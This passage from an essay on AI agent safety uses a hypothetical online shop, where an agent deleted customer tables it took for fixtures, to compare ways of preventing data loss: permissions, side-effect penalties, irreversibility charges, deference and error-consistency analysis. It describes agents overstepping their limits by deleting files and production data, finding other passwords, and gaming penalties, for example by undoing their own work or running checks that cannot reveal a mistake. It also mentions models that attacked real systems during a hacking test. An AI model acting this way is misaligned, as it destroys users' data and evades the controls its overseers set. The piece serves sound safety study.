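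*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such actions as a problem of authorization. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. Every task in the paper's benchmark can be completed without overstepping, and nobody is attacking the agent. In one case, three of the four coding agents tested deleted a file called `.env.old`. An agent could delete it because it assumes it may delete anything the user hasn't protected, or because it infers from the name that nobody needs the file. The deletion looks the same either way, but clearer permissions would help only if the agent had misjudged what it was allowed to delete.

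### Blaming the tool or the person who gave access

Users of database tools have traditionally held this responsibility. Madden sums up this attitude as "be sure you know what you're doing", with any lost data being the user's own fault. He thinks people should be able to delegate database work safely, so he calls these losses tool failures. He says agents fall into the same traps as new users, only faster. Although he finds it easy to sneer at a developer who gives an agent production credentials, and concedes that this is considered bad practice, many developers do it because it is convenient.

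A similar argument followed when models attacked real systems during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers blamed the testers for allowing access to the open internet. Others doubted that the models had gone "rogue", since hacking into systems could well have been part of the goal they were given. The second objection doesn't apply to the shop, where deleting customers was never part of the task.

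In the shop, several explanations are true at once:

| Explanation of the loss | What it suggests fixing | How the fix could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked a fact | Add a note saying what `accounts` holds | The next misleading table has no note |
| The agent didn't check | Penalize lost data in training | The agent runs a check that can't reveal its mistake |
| The tool made deletion too easy | Remove the `CASCADE` hint | The agent lists all three tables itself |
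| The developer gave it production access | Use separate passwords | The agent finds another password |

Any one of these fixes might have prevented the loss, so a team can choose one without first deciding who was most at fault. It can start with whichever is easiest and most reliable, usually separate passwords. Blame matters more for deciding who pays for the damage and who has a reason to prevent the next loss. If everyone blamed only the developer or only Prisma, the other would have less reason to make changes, such as Prisma removing its reset command or developers moving their passwords.

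### A penalty for changing the world

A designer could also try to build care into the agent's objective. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because it is rewarded only for moving the box. The designer can penalize breaking the vase but can't list everything else the robot might damage, so the researchers consider a general penalty for changing the environment.

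Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

```
r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})
```

Here `r` is the reward for taking action `a_t` in state `s_t`. The baseline `s'` is the state used for comparison, `d` measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one, but will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

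The choice of baseline can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make. In a live online shop, it would have a reason to stop customers from closing their accounts. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own work. For example, an agent told to rescue records from a disk that is about to be wiped could copy them, collect the reward and then delete the copies to avoid a penalty, since the records would have been lost without it.

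Krakovna and colleagues produced both kinds of behaviour in small simulated worlds. Their method avoids both by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. It also projects the two outcomes forward to catch delayed effects, which in a database could include a migration scheduled for that night.

The measure `d` matters as well. Unreachability charges the agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all possible states. Attainable utility, a measure by Turner and colleagues, is the average change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Here is what each would charge for deleting rows from a table of three, if nobody can restore them and attainable utility has one goal for each row, to keep it:

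| Rows deleted | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

The relative reachability figures come from counting the possible contents of the table. From a full table, the agent can still reach eight combinations of rows, including the full table and the empty one. After one deletion it can reach only four, so it has lost half of them.

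Unreachability gives the same penalty for deleting one row as for deleting three. In the shop, `TRUNCATE accounts CASCADE` would get no larger a penalty than deleting a single customer. The relative reachability penalty rises with the damage but soon levels off, and would be above 0.999 by 20 rows. The attainable utility penalty, with one goal per row, rises steadily, and would be 0.13 for emptying `accounts` alone and 1 for emptying all three tables.

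### What a false belief does to the penalty

All three measures depend on what the agent could still recover or do afterwards. The shop's agent believed the rows were fixtures that a script could recreate in seconds. If it had calculated the penalty from that belief, all three measures would have given a result close to zero.

The same thing happens if `d` is the time needed to replace the data. Suppose a passing test is worth 1 point, β is 0.01 per hour, and the customer records would take 200 hours to rebuild. The agent could also choose a slower repair that deletes nothing and scores 0.95.

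| How sure the agent is that the rows are fixtures | Expected loss | Penalty | Score for emptying the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 hours | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 20 hours | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 2 hours | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Under a minute | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

The agent chooses the slower repair when it is 90 per cent sure but empties the tables when it is 99 per cent sure, and the switch comes at 97.5 per cent. A larger β would move that point closer to 100 per cent, but no β of a reasonable size would stop an agent that was completely sure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, makes the related point that an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment to avoid side effects, and the shop's agent didn't understand the value of 12,000 rows.

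The penalty works better if something other than the agent calculates it. During training, the designers know which rows are real, so they can base the penalty on the actual loss even when the agent thinks it has deleted fixtures. After many such penalties, the agent may learn to query a table before emptying it. But the training would have to include real data that looks disposable. Otherwise the penalty would never apply, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

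### Charging for every irreversible deletion

Another answer is to penalize irreversible actions whatever the agent believes the data is worth. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a "reversibility regularizer" that discourages such actions, and reports promising results on toy problems. In the shop, the penalty would have applied to emptying `accounts` even though the agent considered the rows worthless.

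The agent must not decide what is irreversible, because it could be wrong about that too. It thought a script could restore the rows. A separate program would have to count the deleted rows and confirm that a usable copy existed elsewhere.

The drawback is that ordinary clean-ups also take longer. Suppose the charge means the agent must get approval before every deletion, and each approval takes a person two minutes. A thousand clean-ups a year would then take about 33 hours to approve. If one of them would have destroyed the shop's records and the person caught it, the approvals would have saved 200 hours. If only one clean-up in 10,000 were that dangerous, the approvals would take about 333 hours to save the same 200. The approvals break even when one clean-up in 6,000 is that dangerous. In practice, dangerous clean-ups would have to be more common than that, because people stop reading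 requests that are nearly always harmless.

The agent could avoid most of these approvals by saving a copy first, which would make the deletion reversible. That takes storage and machine time instead of a person's attention. The separate program would need to check that the copy includes every table the command empties, including `orders` and `invoices`. On a disposable test database, the team could drop the charge altogether, provided that something more reliable than the agent's own belief confirmed that the database was disposable.

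### Deference under uncertainty

An agent that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let the user decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as the off-switch game, in which a person can stop a robot before it acts. The robot benefits from leaving that option open because the person will stop it only when the action would be harmful.

Suppose that emptying the table saves the shop's developer one hour if the rows are fixtures and costs 200 hours if they are customers. Asking takes 15 minutes, and the developer knows the answer. If p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the rows are customers, the expected values in hours are

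```
acting at once = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 200
asking first   = (1 − p) × 1 − 0.25
```

If p is 10 per cent, acting at once loses 19.1 hours on average, while asking first gains 0.65 hours. If p is zero, acting gains 1 hour and asking gains only 0.75, so the agent doesn't ask. Asking is better whenever p exceeds 1 in 800. This is the same threshold given earlier for a check that always works.

The shop's agent could have been certain, and right, that the developer wanted to keep every customer. It was wrong about which rows were customers, and doubt about the developer's preferences would not have led it to ask about that.

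A broader kind of doubt could help. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving an agent an uncertain objective and having it start by assuming that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves. Such an agent would assume that somebody had probably put the rows there for a purpose, and might ask before deleting even rows it was sure were fixtures. But it would also ask about many harmless clean-ups, and so lose about as much useful work as an agent penalized for every deletion. Asking also helps only if the developer knows better than the agent, and at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was consulted and gave the wrong answer.

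### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Another way to classify failures ignores motives and looks at whether the same mistake happens again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

```
error = bias² + variance
```

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They associate bias with misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with industrial accidents.

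Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer and take more actions. One experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and recorded which tests the model's code passed in each run. For the same problem, runs with more actions than usual failed much less consistently than shorter ones, although both groups scored about equally well. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. The research dates from summer 2025 and used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

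A critical reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved as models got larger. It also argues that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability rather than because it has the wrong goal. A response on behalf of the researchers conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, and proposed the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". The critic accepted that the "Hot Mess" paper could fairly have reported the result about longer tasks.

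The shop example supports the objection about ability. If the seed file misled the agent in every run, the agent would delete the customer records every time. That error would be all bias and would look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but it would still be an honest mistake.

The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. Imagine 50 projects in which an agent destroys data in 2 per cent of all runs. The failures could all come from one project with a misleading connection string, or they could be spread evenly:

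| Where the failures occur | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every run of one project | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |
| In 2% of runs of every project | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |

If the failures are spread evenly, a team could have the agent draft three plans independently and go ahead with a deletion only if at least two include it. That would cut the failure rate from 2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. In the project with the misleading connection string, all three plans would include the deletion, so the team would have to correct the string instead.

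Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduces variance, but they warn that this may be impractical when actions can't be undone. Comparing plans before running any of them avoids part of that problem, but works less well if the error develops gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found, across 11 families of models, that capable agents tend to drift away from the usual successful approach in small steps rather than because of a single early mistake. That result assumes that the randomness between runs has no other cause, and it seems to conflict with the terminal study described earlier, in which half the failed runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7. If agents mostly drift, the team would need to compare plans again just before each deletion, using what each agent has learned by then.
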